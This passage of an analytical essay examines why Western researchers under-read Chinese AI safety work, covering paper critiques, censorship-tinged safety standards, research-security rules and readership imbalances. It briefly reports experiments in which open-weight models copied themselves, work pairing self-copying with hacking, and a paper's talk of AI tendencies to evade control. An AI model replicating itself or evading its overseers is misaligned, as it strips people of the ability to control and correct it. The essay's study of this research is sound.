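Logogram offers some of the most specific criticism. It examines a 2021 paper, co-written by Huang Tiejun of Peking University, on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). The paper recommends evolutionary algorithms, which improve a program through repeated variation and selection, as a feasible way to give AI human values. But in the next paragraph, it says that recreating human values this way would be extremely difficult and that only simulating a whole human brain would work. The paper also uses "consciousness" to mean a helpful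 ability to learn in one place and a dangerous tendency to evade control in another.

More recent work has problems too. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory has promoted a move from making AI safe to making "safe AI", with safety built in from the start. The main example is the model SafeWork-R1. Researchers who talk about safety by design usually mean a new kind of system, such as one whose behaviour they can guarantee mathematically, but Logogram found that SafeWork-R1's training didn't obviously differ from the usual process for leading models. The paper on the AI-45° Law sorts safety techniques into layers and puts RLHF in a more advanced layer than "unlearning", although developers often do both through similar kinds of further training.

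The same laboratory's test reports contain a misprinted formula and contradictory results on firewalls, and Fudan University's self-replication paper claimed far more than its experiments showed. A reader who saw these problems first could reasonably be more sceptical of the next Chinese paper.

This evidence doesn't establish that Chinese safety research is worse. Logogram examined three prominent scientists chosen for their public views on risk, not a representative sample of papers, and it credits Shanghai AI Laboratory with much of the best Chinese work on dangerous capabilities. Western safety research also has muddled theories and exaggerated abstracts. Showing a difference in quality would require experts to grade Chinese and Western papers with the names removed. ETO's figures give no sign of a large difference, but they can't settle the question.

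Repeating an experiment on different models is a normal part of science, and Western safety researchers often complain that there is too little of it, so the charge of imitation is also less damaging than it sounds. Some Chinese work also came first. The Fudan group got open-weight models to copy themselves more than a year before Palisade combined copying with hacking. The Shanghai persuasion experiment would be expensive to repeat because it had almost 9,000 participants.

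At a Shanghai event in July 2026, the host of the Cognitive Revolution podcast saw researchers present a way to confine dangerous knowledge to certain parts of a model, so that a developer could switch those parts off. The method closely resembled one that AE Studio, an American company, had developed with Anthropic. He believed the Chinese team had reached the idea independently, but he could find no paper online. Western researchers can't be blamed for not citing such work.

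Poor quality is therefore a good reason to ignore particular papers after reading them, but not to skip Chinese papers in general, which the chemistry results suggest some researchers come close to doing. Qiu and colleagues also checked whether well-publicised cases of research misconduct in China had hurt Chinese scientists. The discount was only slightly larger in subfields where journals had retracted papers, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

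### Suspicion that "safety" means censorship

Foreign readers have grounds for this suspicion. According to China Media Project, standards that China's internet regulator released in 2025 require developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions and to update the questions every month. The standards list 31 safety risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". One set of sample questions, partly written by an organisation that helped draft the standards, treats support for human rights as a possible threat to state power.

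China Media Project also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and instead praised the government's efforts to protect ethnic minority cultures. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed China's AI safety pledge contributed to the standards.

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) measures how closely other words are associated with *anquan* ("safety" or "security") in Chinese AI policy documents from 2023 to 2025. Its score compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance, where 0 means no association and 1 means the words always appear together. The words most closely associated with *anquan* were "stability" (0.24), "testing" (0.23), "rights and interests" (0.23), "threat" (0.21) and "filing" (0.20), which here means registering a service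 with the regulator. In American documents, the words most closely associated with "safety" were "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34).

Those results suggest a greater role for the state in China, but they don't show that safety there means only censorship. Testing and users' rights are ordinary concerns, and "stability" could refer to society or to a computer system that doesn't crash. Policy documents are also a poor guide to what scientists study.

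The evidence that Chinese experts worry about severe risks is fairly strong. By 2024 the Carnegie Endowment saw "mounting evidence" of such concern in research papers, public statements and government documents. Some sceptics suspect that the scientists are only trying to impress foreigners. Logogram points out that many of their warnings come from speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences, which nobody promoted abroad. But it thinks some experts may talk about safety partly to look like far-sighted members of a global elite.

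Whether the suspicion stops people from using Chinese research is less clear. Peking University's labelling rules include political offences, but Microsoft, IBM and Apple still used its data, even though they were the developers with most reason to worry about political bias. Suspicion is more likely to affect policy analysts, who have to judge what a Chinese institution intends, than researchers, who can check a test of laboratory skills by reading the questions.

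### Research-security rules

Western governments have become more careful about scientific work with China. Bucknall and colleagues describe checks academics may have to make, such as looking for a partner's military links and comparing names with sanctions lists. From 2018 to 2022, the US government's China Initiative investigated researchers suspected of passing on technology.

Some of the concern is reasonable. *AI entanglements*, by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, counted nearly 37,000 AI papers that European and Chinese researchers wrote together from 2017 to 2022. Many had possible military or surveillance uses, such as tracking targets or recognising faces. In Britain, 21 percent of all AI papers in 2021 had a Chinese co-author. Gallo and colleagues nevertheless found that Britain's ties with China were weakening relative to what the two countries' growing output would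 predict.

These rules apply to working with Chinese researchers, and nobody needs permission to read or cite a public paper. The chemistry discount was also already there in papers from the 2000s, long before the recent restrictions, so the timing doesn't fit well either. The rules could still reduce citations indirectly, because with fewer joint projects and visits, fewer researchers know one another's work. Wu and colleagues found that the tendency of American and Chinese scientists to write papers together has weakened since 2015.

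The effect may be greatest on research into dangerous capabilities. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint work on tests for chemical, biological or nuclear risks could reveal sensitive information or help a rival improve its models. They consider shared protocols and methods for verifying AI developers' activities more suitable for cooperation. A Western laboratory may therefore be willing to discuss the Shanghai researchers' general approach but not to compare detailed results on pathogens with them.

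### Who reads whom

Western writing on AI safety reaches Chinese readers much more freely than Chinese work reaches readers abroad. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Calvin Duff examined 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI. Two of the essays were *AI 2027* and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, and Duff estimates that coverage of each reached more than a million readers. He found that 85 percent of the sources described the essays without arguing for or against them.

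Chinese readers didn't always get the full text. Only 43 percent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, although all four essays deal with it. One financial news provider translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Duff thinks editors probably made most of these cuts themselves, partly out of caution and partly because their readers were more interested in technology than geopolitics. The sources kept the warnings about losing control of AI largely intact.

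Chinese companies and universities also follow AI safety. Senior staff at a large technology company told the host of the Cognitive Revolution podcast that they used an AI agent to survey the American safety debate every day and write them a report. When Tsinghua's College of AI opened its safety hub, researchers showed slides crediting Apollo Research, METR, Palisade and the UK AI Security Institute. Speakers said they wanted the hub to become like Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, where safety researchers work side by side.

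The host looked for English-language coverage of the launch, but his team found only Tsinghua's own announcement, in Chinese. The Carnegie Endowment had similarly written in June 2025 that little had been publicly reported about China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, four months after its debut.

These examples probably overstate the imbalance. Duff chose four famous essays, and a new university centre is minor news in any country. A fair comparison would count English articles about equally prominent Chinese essays, or Chinese articles about the opening of a safety hub in London. But the citation data is imbalanced in the same direction, with Chinese researchers citing American work far more than American researchers cite Chinese work.

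The imbalance exists partly because Western researchers started earlier, the most capable models are American, and far more Chinese researchers read English than Western researchers read Chinese. It also makes sense for a laboratory that is trying to catch up to follow the leader. The host heard that some people in China regard AI safety as a Western plot to slow the country down, but others still read about it.

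The Tsinghua hub may increase personal contact with foreign researchers. It has a European professor on its founding board, and it plans to host visiting foreign researchers in Beijing and pay for its own students to work at safety centres abroad. If AI safety resembles chemistry, the students' former colleagues abroad may be more likely to read their papers after they return.
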